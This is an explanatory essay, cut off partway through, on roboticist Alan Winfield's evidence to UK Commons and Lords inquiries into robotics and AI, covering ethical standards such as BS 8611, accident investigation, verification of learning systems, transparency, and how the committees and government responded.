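# Alan Winfield's Evidence to UK Parliamentary Inquiries on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence

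## Winfield's written evidence to the Commons inquiry, May 2016

Alan Winfield is a robotics engineer and Professor of Robot Ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol. He gave evidence to two parliamentary inquiries on artificial intelligence, submitting a paper to the House of Commons in May 2016 and answering a House of Lords committee's questions in person in October 2017. He argued that people will trust robots and AI only if ethical principles become technical standards, regulators make some of those standards compulsory, and investigators can find out why a system caused harm.

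Winfield took a doctorate in digital communications at Hull in 1984, then co-founded and led the company APD Communications until he joined UWE Bristol in 1992, according to the university's staff profile, *Alan Winfield*. His engineering work included communications systems for the Channel Tunnel and secure radio for the police, according to BBC Radio 4's *The Life Scientific* (2017). Engineers call such systems safety-critical because their failure can cause serious harm. In 1993 he co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

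A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject, takes evidence and publishes a report with recommendations to the government. The Commons Science and Technology Committee launched its inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It asked four questions, on jobs and skills, on whether Britain was exploiting the technology's opportunities, on research and funding, and on social, legal and ethical issues. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), records 67 written submissions and 12 oral witnesses, who did not include Winfield.

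In *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, Winfield answered only the fourth question, in 13 numbered paragraphs that the committee published as ROB0070. Winfield (2016) explains in *Written evidence submitted to the UK Parliamentary Select Committee* that he drafted the paper at the request of EPSRC, the research council for engineering, and its UK-RAS Network for robotics and autonomous systems. The network also included a shortened version in its own submission.

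### Public attitudes

Winfield's evidence begins with public fears of robots. He thought many were misplaced and suspected press hype, but he considered worries about jobs and privacy genuine. His figures came from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. It polled 27,801 people in 28 countries at the end of 2014, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015). Winfield left out the 2012 answers from people with and without experience of robots (European Commission, 2012), which are worth comparing with the later figures.

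| Eurobarometer result | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive view of robots, all respondents | 70% | 64% |
| Positive view, people with experience of robots | 88% | 82% |
| Positive view, people without experience | 68% | 60% |
| Agree that robots require careful management | 91% | 89% |
| Have used a robot | 1 in 8 | 1 in 7 |

Winfield drew attention to the 22-point gap in 2014 between people who had experience of robots and people who had none. He did not say outright that experience causes approval, and the survey does not show that it does. Interviewers questioned each person only once, so nobody can tell whether people warmed to robots after using them or used them because they already liked the idea. Somebody who buys a robot vacuum cleaner probably liked the idea beforehand. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed 80,396 responses from 2012, 2014 and 2017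 and found more favourable attitudes among men, people with more schooling and white-collar workers. If these groups also meet robots more often, that would explain part of the gap.

Even if experience with robots caused the entire 22-point gap in approval, it would have made little difference over those two years. The share of people who had used a robot rose by about 1.8 percentage points, which would have raised overall approval by 0.4 of a point. Approval instead fell by six points, dropping among both people who had used a robot and people who had not. Gnambs and Appel found that general attitudes were more negative again by 2017, and that attitudes towards robots at work had declined especially sharply.

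The 89% who wanted careful management are better support for Winfield's case, although "careful management" could mean anything from clear instructions to a licensing regime. The sentiment has lasted. In the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 84% wanted careful management of AI in the workplace, though that is a narrower question. In the earlier surveys, interviewers described a robot as a machine that helps people, such as a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner or a rescue machine. This limits the surveys' use to an inquiry into AI, because the answers provide very little evidence about attitudes to software.

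### From ethics to standards to regulation

To remedy mistrust, Winfield proposed what he called an ethics roadmap, based on the idea that ethics inform standards and standards underpin regulation. A standard here is a published technical specification or guide, voluntary unless a law or regulator requires it. He set this within responsible research and innovation, a movement to make researchers think about consequences and consult the public while they work. He cited EPSRC's version, which asks researchers to "anticipate, reflect, engage and act".

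For the ethical link he offered the Principles of Robotics, which came out of a workshop that EPSRC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council held in 2010. Winfield was one of the 14 authors. In summary, the five principles are:

- Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
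- Robots are products, so their design process should assure safety and security.
- Robots are manufactured artefacts. Their design should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and it should be plain that they are machines.
- For every robot it should be possible to say who is legally responsible.

For the second link he pointed to BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices*, a guide to the ethical design of robots that the British Standards Institution had published only weeks earlier, on 30 April 2016. A new edition replaced it in 2023. Winfield later noted in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* that BS 8611 incorporates the Principles of Robotics. The standard sets out 20 ethical hazards in four categories: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. It uses the method of an ordinary safety assessment, in which designers list what could go wrong, judge how serious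 it is and reduce it, but with a broader definition of harm. Ethical harm covers whatever is likely to damage people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is anything that could cause such harm, and ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

Deception, one of the societal hazards, shows how the chain is meant to work. The relevant ethical principle is the fourth in the list above. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, applied it to an imaginary robot teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras and an internet connection. The hazard is that the bear deceives the child, and the specific risk is that she comes to believe it has feelings for her. They rated the likelihood as medium, and their mitigation was to design the chatbot so that it never produces sentences like "I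 like you" or "why are you sad?". They also recommended removing the bear's child-minder mode, which let parents watch and listen, because they judged the danger of parents relying on it too great.

The method is weaker at the next step, checking that the mitigation works. A trade-press guide, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), lists six ways to check, including trials with users, software verification and expert guidance. A filter on a chatbot's sentences is easy to test, but it is much harder to test whether a four-year-old still thinks the bear loves her. Winfield and Winkle concede that there are no agreed measures for comparable psychological hazards such as over-trust. They also call the whole process subjective, because it depends on the assessment team's imagination.

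BS 8611, the standard that Winfield put forward as the link between ethics and regulation, could not in its 2016 form have been the basis for a legal requirement on this hazard. It is guidance, and according to the same trade-press guide, its foreword rules out claims of compliance, so a regulator could hardly certify a toy against it. Somebody would first have had to rewrite parts of it as testable requirements.

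The submission does not explain how a voluntary standard becomes binding, but Winfield's later work does. A licensing authority can refuse to let a system operate until its maker shows compliance, and a government can require compliance from anyone who wants a public contract. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, add that standards sometimes need "teeth". They also admit that a straight line from ethics to standards to regulation simplifies a process with many other factors. Manufacturers adopted the WiFi standard because their products would not sell without it, and legislators sometimes pass a law first and leave engineers to write the standard afterwards. The chain is therefore a rough account of how governance happens, but it is more useful as advice on what to build in a field that had principles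 and hardly any rules.

Winfield did not want one law for all robots. He quoted the conclusion of RoboLaw, an EU research project that had studied driverless cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. Its researchers thought the field was too broad for a single solution, since some applications might need new, fine-grained rules while lawmakers could adapt existing law for many others.

### The airliner argument

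In the paper's eighth paragraph, Winfield argued that people trust a technology if it brings benefits, is safe and well regulated, and is robustly investigated when accidents happen. He gave the example of airliners, attributing their safety to tough certification before they fly and thorough investigation after crashes, as well as good design. He then asked whether driverless cars should have a regulator like the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) and a counterpart to Britain's air accident investigators. Two years later, Winfield and Jirotka called it "reasonable to suggest" that some types of robot should have both.

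The fullest version is in *Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars* (2016), an article Winfield wrote for the robotics website Robohub in April. He imagined two ways events could unfold after a driverless car kills a teenage cyclist. In the first, the police cannot interpret the car's data and have to let the manufacturer investigate itself. Weeks later the company announces that the AI met an "unexpected situation", says it has fixed the fault, pays compensation and withholds the technical details as intellectual property. People petition for a ban, and hasty legislation sets the industry back years. In the second, an independent driverless car accident branch investigates. It reads the car's logs, which are in a standard format, explains the fault at a press conference within days, orders a recall and tells every other manufacturer to check for the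 same defect. Winfield expected driverless cars to save lives, and he feared a backlash like the European one against genetically modified food.

Winfield did not spell out one respect in which the analogy holds well. Cars of the same model running the same software share its faults, much as aircraft of one type share a design flaw, so a single investigation can make a whole fleet safer. When a human driver makes a mistake, investigators learn about only that driver. The case for an investigation branch is therefore stronger for these cars than for ordinary road crashes.

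Other parts of the comparison carry over less easily:

- **Numbers.** Airliner crashes are rare, and investigators can spend a year or more on each. Britain has well over a thousand road deaths a year. A driverless car branch could examine every serious crash while the cars were few, but would have to choose its cases as they multiplied.
- **Speed.** Winfield's imaginary investigators post hourly updates and report within days. Air accident investigators do not work at that pace, and part of their authority comes from taking their time.
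- **Separation of powers.** In British aviation the investigators establish causes and make recommendations, while the regulator decides what airlines and manufacturers must do. Winfield's imaginary branch finds the fault, orders the recall and approves the repair. An investigator with those powers might one day have to report that its own earlier approval was the mistake.
- **Readable causes.** A log can show what a car sensed and did. It may not show why a neural network chose that action, which is the black box problem that Winfield took up later in the paper.

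None of these problems is fatal, and a government could deal with the first three when designing the institution. A more serious doubt is whether investigations make people trust aircraft. Airliners also have an excellent safety record and strict certification, and Winfield offered no evidence on which of these earns passengers' confidence. Perhaps people trust aircraft because they so seldom crash, in which case investigations prevent accidents but do little for trust directly. Winfield and Jirotka, however, describe air accident investigation as a social process that brings closure, provided the public sees it as impartial. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it. Independent investigators would still be worth having if they did nothing for trust, because they make the technology safer.

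### Software AI and the problem of verification

Winfield then acknowledged that his first eight paragraphs were mainly about robots, because most of the work on ethics and regulation had focused on them. A robot is a physical object, so it is easier to define and regulate than an AI system spread across remote computers. Yet search engines, machine translation and digital assistants were already everywhere, and he concluded that the social and ethical impact of AI needed to be addressed with "greater urgency". His remaining analysis fills two paragraphs. He cited only one initiative in progress, a programme on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the international engineers' association, where he co-chaired the committee on general principles.

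The two paragraphs on AI concern what he called critical systems, whose decisions have real consequences for human safety or well-being. His examples were medical diagnosis and driverless car autopilots. He wrote that existing critical software contained no AI because engineers generally regarded AI systems as impossible to verify for such uses. Besides the black box problem, the reason he gave was that AI systems can learn. Verifying a system means showing, by proof or testing, that it behaves as specified, and current methods typically assume that its behaviour will not change afterwards. A system that learns changes its behaviour by definition, so evidence gathered before the learning no longer describes it.

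On his blog in April, Winfield (2016), in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, wrote that learning was "likely to" render verification invalid. The submission states without qualification that it does. By 2018 Winfield and Jirotka had gone back to "likely to". The cautious version is correct, because although learning removes a guarantee about behaviour that can change, engineers can put fixed limits around the part that learns. The 2017 guide to BS 8611 mentions independent safety systems that reduce the effects of a failure, and a separate "ethical verification system" that monitors the main controller. If a simple, fixed device cuts the motor whenever a robot arm moves too fast, engineers can verify that device in the usual way, and its guarantee holds whatever the arm learns.

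A more basic objection is that many AI models do not learn in use at all. Their developers train them, freeze the result and release it, so the learning ends before verification begins. The developers can test version 1, release it, then train version 2 and test that, as they would with any software update. For such systems the argument from learning shows only that every new version needs new tests, which is expensive but familiar to engineers. The argument still applies fully to machines that go on adapting after delivery. Identical robots may then learn different things and come to pose different risks, in effect becoming separate versions, so BS 8611 recommended that designers and operators be able to identify the changes in each one.

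However, freezing a model does not make it easy to verify. Verification needs a specification, and people use machine learning largely for tasks that nobody knows how to specify. For example, no engineer can write down exactly which patterns of pixels represent a pedestrian. Since 2016 researchers have built tools that prove properties of small trained networks, but each property must be stated exactly, such as that a collision-avoidance network advises a right turn whenever another aircraft closes in from the left. Where no such statement exists, testers have to sample situations and estimate how often the system fails, and the sample may miss an important situation. The streets can also change after the model is frozen. Winfield mentioned a related difficulty in passing, writing that very large training sets pose "another problem for verification". That remark has held up better than his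 main argument because it also applies to frozen models.

Other witnesses agreed with Winfield in 2016. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the same inquiry that "no clear paths exist" for verifying autonomous systems whose behaviour changes with time, and David Lane of Heriot-Watt University wrote that traditional software verification could not extend to them. The UK-RAS Network called the task "extremely challenging", though its agreement counts for less because its submission drew on Winfield's. These witnesses were also thinking of machines that adapt during deployment. Stephen Muggleton, who spoke for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, came closer to testing by version. He wanted a method for finding exactly where a learning system had failed, so that its makers could retrain it.

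Winfield allowed that the verification problem "may not be intractable" and cited two EPSRC projects on it. His statement that critical systems contained no AI soon went out of date, because companies did not wait for verification research to catch up. Gnambs and Appel mention that Waymo began testing driverless cars without a safety driver in the autumn of 2017, and Winfield soon wrote that trials of driverless cars had led to several deaths. His question about who would investigate therefore became more pressing than his doubt about whether anyone would deploy such systems.

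### The two recommendations

The paper ends with two short requests. One is for renewed public engagement and consultation to address fears about robots and AI. The Eurobarometer figures show that people had such fears, but not that consultation would change them. A stronger reason to consult people is Winfield's own concession that some of their worries were justified, because the purpose is then to learn from the public as well as to calm it.

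The other was for a group to work out what governance frameworks and regulatory bodies Britain needed for robotics and AI. Winfield suggested that the group might be a Royal Commission, a formal inquiry appointed by the government. The idea came from the Labour MP Tom Watson, who had raised it two months earlier when discussing the effect of robots on jobs.

Both requests are milder than the argument that precedes them. Winfield did not ask the committee to recommend compulsory standards or to keep neural networks out of critical systems, although he had remarked that developers could avoid the black box problem by using other kinds of AI. He also did not ask for a driverless car authority or an accident investigation branch. It was for the group to decide whether Britain should have either.

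## What the Commons committee took from the evidence, and the government's reply

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on 12 October 2016. The committee cited Winfield by name twice, both times in the chapter on ethical and legal issues, which covers verification, transparency, bias, privacy, liability and governance. It also cited the UK-RAS Network, whose submission included a shortened version of his text, so some of his ideas may have reached the MPs without his name on them.

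### The two citations by name

The committee first cited Winfield in paragraph 45, on whether anyone can find out how an AI system reached a decision. It began with the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In one game AlphaGo played a move so unusual that commentators assumed it had malfunctioned, and nobody could fully explain the move afterwards. That does no harm in a board game, but the innovation foundation Nesta had warned that patients might refuse to accept an algorithm's recommendations about their treatment. The committee then reported that Winfield had stressed the need to be able to "inspect" algorithms, so that if a decision proved "disastrously wrong", people could investigate the logic behind it.

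Dave Coplin of Microsoft had used the word "inspect" in evidence that the committee quoted immediately before, but it does not appear in Winfield's paper. Winfield had asked how we investigate the logic of such a decision, and answered a paragraph later that nobody can if the system is a trained neural network. The committee left out his answer. A company can meet a demand for inspection by opening its code to an investigator, but if Winfield was right, a neural network's code would not explain the decision. The remedy would then be to use other kinds of AI in critical systems, which would ask much more of industry.

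Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, told the committee that his field had pursued slightly better performance and left interpretation as "a secondary goal", though it was now making progress. By his account, the difficulty was partly due to neglect, whereas Winfield thought the problem might be insoluble for neural networks. The committee did not compare the two views. It turned to the European Union's new data protection law, which it understood would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Winfield, however, was concerned with investigators who have to establish what went wrong, and who may need far more detail than a refused loan applicant would want.

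The second citation, in paragraph 62, is Winfield's airliner argument. The committee quoted him accurately on both regulation and accident investigation, to support the suggestion that a secure regulatory environment may help to build public trust. It left out the question his argument led to, about a regulator and an accident investigation branch for driverless cars. On the regulator, another witness, Philip Nelson, chair of Research Councils UK, thought that a need for something like the Civil Aviation Authority would "probably arise" as the technology developed. Nobody in the report took up the investigation branch, and the committee made no recommendation on accident investigation, which was Winfield's most concrete idea.

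The committee also made little use of Winfield's evidence on standards, the middle link in his chain. It headed the relevant pages "Governance: standards and regulations", but mentioned neither BS 8611 nor the Principles of Robotics. It quoted Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB, who said in June that standards and legal frameworks were not keeping up with the technology. Wilson may have meant standards for industrial robots, but BS 8611 had come out two months earlier, and Winfield had told the committee about it in his paper.

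The committee also considered bias, which Winfield's paper does not mention. The MPs described how Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and cited Ansgar Koene and Yohko Hatada of the University of Nottingham, who explained that any system trained on data can absorb the prejudices of whoever chose the data. They also discussed DeepMind's access to NHS patient records. Another topic was autonomous weapons, which Winfield mentioned only through the first of the Principles of Robotics. Several of these problems had already arisen in ordinary software, a part of the field that Winfield had covered in two paragraphs.

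### The UK-RAS Network's submission

The committee cited the network five times. Two of the citations, on retraining workers and on research funding, have nothing to do with Winfield's paper. The other three are closer to his subject:

- **Verification (paragraph 40).** The network's reasoning about systems that learn in use matches Winfield's, but the phrase that the committee quoted, "extremely challenging", is not in his paper.
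- **Governance frameworks (paragraph 59).** The committee cited the network, together with Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for the view that ethical and legal questions deserved attention now and that suitable frameworks were needed. Winfield had asked for much the same, but so had the trade association techUK and the government's own innovation agency.
- **A body like the Civil Aviation Authority (paragraph 62).** After Nelson's remark the committee added a "see also" reference to the network's submission.

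The third citation, a footnote to someone else's evidence, is the most likely to have come from Winfield. His paper makes the same comparison, and the network's submission drew on that paper. Nelson may have got the idea the same way, because one of the councils he represented, EPSRC, had asked Winfield for the text. He may equally have thought of it himself, since aviation is the obvious example of a dangerous technology that people trust. At most, Winfield was behind three further citations.

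### His requests and the committee's recommendations

Winfield had asked for a group, perhaps a Royal Commission, to plan Britain's governance of the technology. The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI, establish principles for developing and applying it, and advise the government on any regulation needed. Its members would include lawyers, social scientists and philosophers as well as engineers, with places for industry, charities and the public.

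The two bodies would have had different jobs, despite their similarity. Winfield's group would have designed institutions and could then have disbanded. The committee's Commission would have been permanent, but its first task was to write principles, and Winfield had already offered the committee a set from 2010. His complaint was about what came after principles, and the committee's plan left the Commission to decide whether to advise regulation.

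The committee credited the idea of a commission to other people. The Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in joint evidence with two other organisations, had proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, after Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Warnock's inquiry led to a statutory regulator for fertility clinics, so the comparison implied more than advice. Nesta had made the case for a Machine Intelligence Commission, with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. In February 2016 its chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, wrote that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". That was a month before Tom Watson suggested the Royal Commission that Winfield cited, and three months before Winfield's submission. So many people were asking for a commission that the committee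 would very probably have recommended one without Winfield's evidence.

The committee's proposal that the Commission run a "programme of wide ranging public dialogue" closely matches Winfield's other request, for renewed public engagement. Here too the committee named other witnesses. Nick Jennings, who spoke for the Royal Society's machine learning group, said engagement had to start now, unlike with genetically modified crops, where it had come too late. Winfield had drawn the same lesson from GM food in his article on driverless cars, though not in his evidence.

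The committee also had a broader idea than Winfield of what public dialogue was for. He wanted it to address public fears, while some witnesses thought the public should help decide what engineers build. Paul Doyle of Hereward College, which supports young people with disabilities, described a "massive disconnect" between the products of university laboratories and the needs of thousands of homes. A group called Pupils 2 Parliament consulted 61 primary school children, whose top priority for robots was to help disabled people "move and walk". Existing efforts to involve the public fell well short of this. Sciencewise, the national centre for public dialogue on science, had held a workshop that March called "RAS Policy and the Public", but it invited policymakers, academics and industry leaders.

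The committee quoted two passages from Winfield, on investigating decisions and on airliners, but neither led to a specific recommendation. The recommendations that resemble his requests were based on other people's evidence. He helped the committee explain why governance mattered, and he agreed with much of what it proposed, but nothing in the report indicates that its proposals would have been different without him.

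### The case against early regulation

The committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but that careful scrutiny should begin at once. Its interim chair, Tania Mathias, repeated both points in the press notice, published by Wired-Gov as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). She added that a new industry partnership, whose founders included Google and Amazon, did not absolve the government of its responsibilities.

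Two witnesses argued against regulating too early. Rob Buckingham, who ran the UK Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre, RACE, spoke at the first hearing on 24 May, recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Speaking of driverless cars, he warned against putting "too much red tape around this at the wrong time". He wanted companies to test openly in Britain, and regulators to act when they had more information about the problems. His centre had some interest in the matter, since the Authority had asked in its written evidence for permanent, world-class test facilities for robots. The second witness, techUK, warned that over-regulation at this stage could stall or even stifle innovation and put Britain's lead at risk.

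The warning from techUK is weak because over-regulation is harmful by definition, and the committee quoted no example from techUK of a rule that would cause harm. The association also told the same inquiry that governance frameworks were "vital". Innovate UK reported a "genuine request" from researchers and companies for legal and ethical governance, because they wanted to know what to plan for. Buckingham's point is better because a regulator who writes rules before anyone knows how a technology fails may guard against the wrong dangers, and such rules can be hard to remove.

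Winfield's paper does not discuss how regulation might burden innovators, so any answer to Buckingham has to come from arguments Winfield made for other purposes. He never proposed sector-wide rules. He had followed the RoboLaw project in rejecting a single law for all robots, and the committee's "too soon" does not contradict that. His airliner example also shows that an industry can grow very large under strict regulation. It is weaker evidence about when to regulate, because aviation's rules accumulated over decades, many of them after crashes, which is roughly the order Buckingham recommended.

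Accident investigation is the best answer, although Winfield did not use it this way. An investigation branch collects the information that Buckingham wanted regulators to have before they acted, without restricting what anyone may build. Companies would have to record data and hand it over, and some would resist, but this is a lighter burden than certification. The committee could have recommended such a branch for driverless cars and still held that general regulation was premature.

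The committee also had evidence of the drawbacks of waiting. The Law Society pointed out that if Parliament leaves liability for driverless cars to the courts, the law develops only after something has gone wrong, which can be expensive and stressful for everyone affected. In July 2016 the government proposed a partial remedy. It would extend compulsory motor insurance to accidents that happen while the car is in full control, and the courts would decide who was responsible under existing law. This was the kind of targeted adaptation that RoboLaw described, so ministers were already regulating one application at a time. However, insurance only determines who pays, so the proposal left nobody responsible for finding out why the car crashed.

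### The Turing Institute's offer and the government's reply

The Alan Turing Institute was the first to respond. Its chief executive, Alan Wilson, wrote to the committee's new chair, Stephen Metcalfe, on 21 October 2016. In the letter, which the committee published on 3 November, Wilson said that if the recommendation went ahead, the institute would "very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission" (Alan Turing Institute, 2016). His offer depended on a decision that ministers had yet to make, and the committee had no power to create the Commission itself. Tech Monitor overstated the offer in calling it a big step towards a British AI ethics board and reporting that the institute had agreed to work with the government.

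Ministers had reasons to think they could do without a new body. The government had told the inquiry that it would keep working with the national academies, the Turing Institute and others to inform its decisions on the ethics and governance of AI. On the day the committee reported, the Royal Society (2016) announced that it and the British Academy were already reviewing the governance of data and machine learning, and said it hoped the results would be useful to the government. In a letter of 30 November about a separate report on robotics and AI, the Prime Minister, Theresa May, summed up the committee's work as a case for more coordination through a government strategy and for skills in science and engineering (10 Downing Street, 2016). Those are the themes of the committee's chapters on jobs and research, rather than of its chapter on ethics.

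In March 2015 the coalition government had promised a leadership council for robotics and told officials to set it up, but no council appeared. When the committee asked why, the government replied that "things have moved on". Ministers had failed to create a body they had agreed to, so one that only a select committee had proposed was in a weak position.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published the government's response on 16 January 2017. Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who chaired the two academies' data governance project, welcomed it the next day as a "signal" in a statement from the Royal Society (2017). They said the government would draw on expertise to establish the best principles and the soundest regulation for technologies like AI. The government could do this without creating a new body, and it did not create the Commission.

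The committee did not pursue the matter in a further report. The UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page lists the report, Wilson's letter and the government's response, and gives the inquiry's closing date as 3 May 2017, the day Parliament dissolved for a general election. Winfield had wanted a group to work out which regulatory bodies Britain needed, but by then nobody had taken this on. By 2018 the government was looking to other bodies for advice, such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*.

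## Oral evidence to the Lords, October 2017, and the Lords report of 2018

The House of Lords appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017, eight weeks after the Commons inquiry closed. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses, according to its report, *AI in the UK* (2018).

Winfield gave evidence to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 17 October 2017, alongside Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the IEEE Standards Association. Their answers to questions 18 to 28 are in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017). The two men worked together on the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, which Karachalios had launched. Winfield sat on its executive and chaired P7001, a working group that was drafting a standard on transparency. Karachalios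 raised more political concerns than Winfield did. He warned that software was now "above law", that constant data-gathering was eroding democracy, and that people must remain able to overrule computers, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he ignored a false warning of an American attack.

### An AI is a machine, and people answer for it

Clement-Jones began by asking whether AI raised new ethical questions. Winfield answered that AIs are engineered systems, like washing machines and word processors, and that engineers should build them to the same good practice. He said safety-critical ones, such as driverless car autopilots, should be as provably safe as an aircraft autopilot.

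Lord Levene cited the case of a washing machine that had caught fire and gutted a house, and asked whether its maker or the maker of the failed circuit board was responsible. Winfield said that responsibility normally falls on the company that assembles the final product, such as Airbus or Boeing. He said that owners and operators may also be responsible, but that an AI never can be. He agreed with Clement-Jones that nobody could be liable for every consequence, because no AI is free of risk.

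The final-assembler rule suits a car or a care robot, which one company sells as a finished product. It is harder to apply when a hospital buys a model from one firm, adapts it to its own records and connects it to another firm's software, because no single company assembles and sells the finished system as Boeing does an aircraft. Some academics told the committee that Parliament might have to decide whether AI should have legal personality. The committee did not settle the matter, but asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to consider whether existing liability law was adequate.

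Winfield made one exception to his view of AI as an ordinary machine. He warned that social AI, such as chatbots, care robots and robot toys, can deceive people into thinking that it cares about them, and that they may become attached to it. He said that an AI can no more care about someone than a washing machine can. He gave no argument for this claim, and had just told the peers that science has no theory of natural intelligence. But his warning does not depend on the claim, since a company can exploit a lonely customer's attachment whether or not the AI can care about the customer.

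The committee's report opens with an imagined day on which a bank's telephone agent, Sarah, turns out to be software. The customer is a little unnerved but does not "particularly mind". The committee did ask industry to create a voluntary way to tell consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions. That would help a loan applicant but would not cover a robot pet that acts as if it loves its owner.

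### Research ethics, bias and wealth

Winfield wanted every AI engineer to have training in ethics, and AI research projects to need ethical approval, as medical research does. Baroness Bakewell asked how anyone would agree on who should give that approval. He called that "a great question" and moved on to standards. The medical comparison is also weak because a medical ethics committee mainly protects the people who take part in a study, whereas many AI projects have no participants, and any harm comes later, to users the researchers never meet. An approval committee would often be guessing about products that did not yet exist. The Lords made a milder recommendation, that funding bodies require applicants to show awareness of the implications of their research and how others might misuse it.

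Winfield said that a biased AI is badly designed, because its makers have not curated its data, and that design teams should reflect the gender, age and ethnic mix of the people they serve. Karachalios, whom the committee quoted at length on bias, thought that nobody could remove it entirely and that engineers should make their preferences explicit. Karachalios's answer is more realistic because, as the committee noted, data can accurately describe an unfair society, so careful collection alone does not solve the problem.

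Winfield also thought everyone should share the wealth that AI creates, partly because taxpayers had funded the underlying research. He suggested that the large AI companies pay their taxes, and that governments look at a universal basic income or a negative income tax. Winfield, who by his own account was not an economist, then said that decades of rising productivity and stagnant wages "can only be because of automation". He offered no evidence for that, and economists also blame weaker trade unions and competition from imports.

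### Compulsory standards and a watchdog

Two days before the session, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had published a government-commissioned review on growing Britain's AI industry. Lord St John of Bletso understood it to say that AI needed no regulation, and asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Winfield replied that Britain needed standards more than regulation, because standards are "the hidden infrastructure of the modern world". But he said that where an AI is part of a safety-critical system, the standards "need to be mandated". He referred the peers to his Commons evidence, where he had described the same progression from ethics to standards to regulation.

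Lord Swinfen asked who would write the standards, since the Civil Service was probably not at the forefront of AI. Winfield named the professional and standards bodies, including the IEEE and the British Standards Institution. These bodies have the expertise, but relying on them would give their committees considerable power, because once a regulator makes a standard compulsory, the engineers who wrote it have in effect drafted part of the law. Some of those engineers may work for the companies it covers.

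In a separate answer on regulation, Karachalios said he wanted the law to require human oversight of critical systems and of systems that influence public opinion. He argued that good regulation helps a technology to spread because people trust it, and agreed with Viscount Ridley's suggestion that bad regulation could stifle innovation.

Clement-Jones finally asked each witness for one recommendation. Karachalios wanted schools to teach children how to make sense of the world as well as digital skills. Winfield asked for "a kind of AI watchdog", an idea he had earlier credited to a report from the Alan Turing Institute.

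Winfield first compared the watchdog to the bodies that supervise airlines, and was unsure whether Britain needed one or several, perhaps one for care robots and another for driverless cars. By the end of the session, he described it as a body that would find the balance between too much regulation and too little, and make recommendations to the government. Clement-Jones asked if he meant to build on the AI council that Hall had proposed, and Winfield said yes. But an advisory body would lack an aviation regulator's power to ground aircraft. The council was also an odd starting point for a watchdog because it came out of a plan to expand the industry. Winfield did not say which powers the watchdog should have, so the committee could have met his final request by recommending another advisory body.

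### The "hard line" on transparency

In 2016 Winfield had told the Commons that it was impossible to understand a trained neural network's decision by examining its internal structure, a difficulty known as the black box problem. Such a network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be billions, until most of the network's answers are right. An investigator with access can print out every weight, but none is labelled "cyclist", for example, and each decision depends on a great many of them.

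Winfield told the Lords that, whatever an AI decides, people should "always—always" be able to discover the reason. He admitted that this could be very difficult in practice. He also expected many AI researchers to be cross with him, because he was in effect saying that nobody should use opaque systems such as deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers. If such a system causes harm, he said, "we simply cannot find out what went wrong".

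Ridley asked whether AlphaGo, the Go program whose unexplained move the Commons committee had discussed, already failed Winfield's test. Winfield said it did, and challenged researchers to invent explainable systems, which he did not think technically impossible. Clement-Jones asked whether it was already too late. Winfield thought it might be, but said Parliament could still refuse to accept, for example, a medical diagnosis system nobody could explain. Ridley then asked whether the transparency required might depend on the situation, so that an opaque system would be acceptable in a game but not in medicine. Winfield agreed, and said he was mainly concerned with safety-critical systems.

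Exempting games did little to narrow Winfield's position, because his definition of safety-critical systems included those that could cause physical, financial or psychological harm. That definition covers a bank's lending software and a chatbot that could drive a user to despair.

Winfield made a larger concession to Lord Giddens, apparently without noticing. Giddens said that medicine could never make every decision transparent, and that it relied instead on a professional code and on people being able to question decisions. Winfield replied, "I absolutely agree." If those safeguards are enough for doctors, he needed a reason to hold machines to a stricter rule. One possible reason is that a doctor's mistake usually harms one patient, whereas a fault in diagnostic software can recur in every hospital that uses it.

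### The crash investigator and the care robot's owner

Karachalios was the first to distinguish transparency from explainability. He took full transparency to mean having the source code, which shows how the system was written but "does not explain anything". Winfield used "transparency" differently and gave two examples. After a driverless car crashes, investigators need to understand the cause, which requires transparency but not necessarily explainability. An elderly person living with a care robot needs explainability, because she should be able to ask it, "Why did you just do that?"

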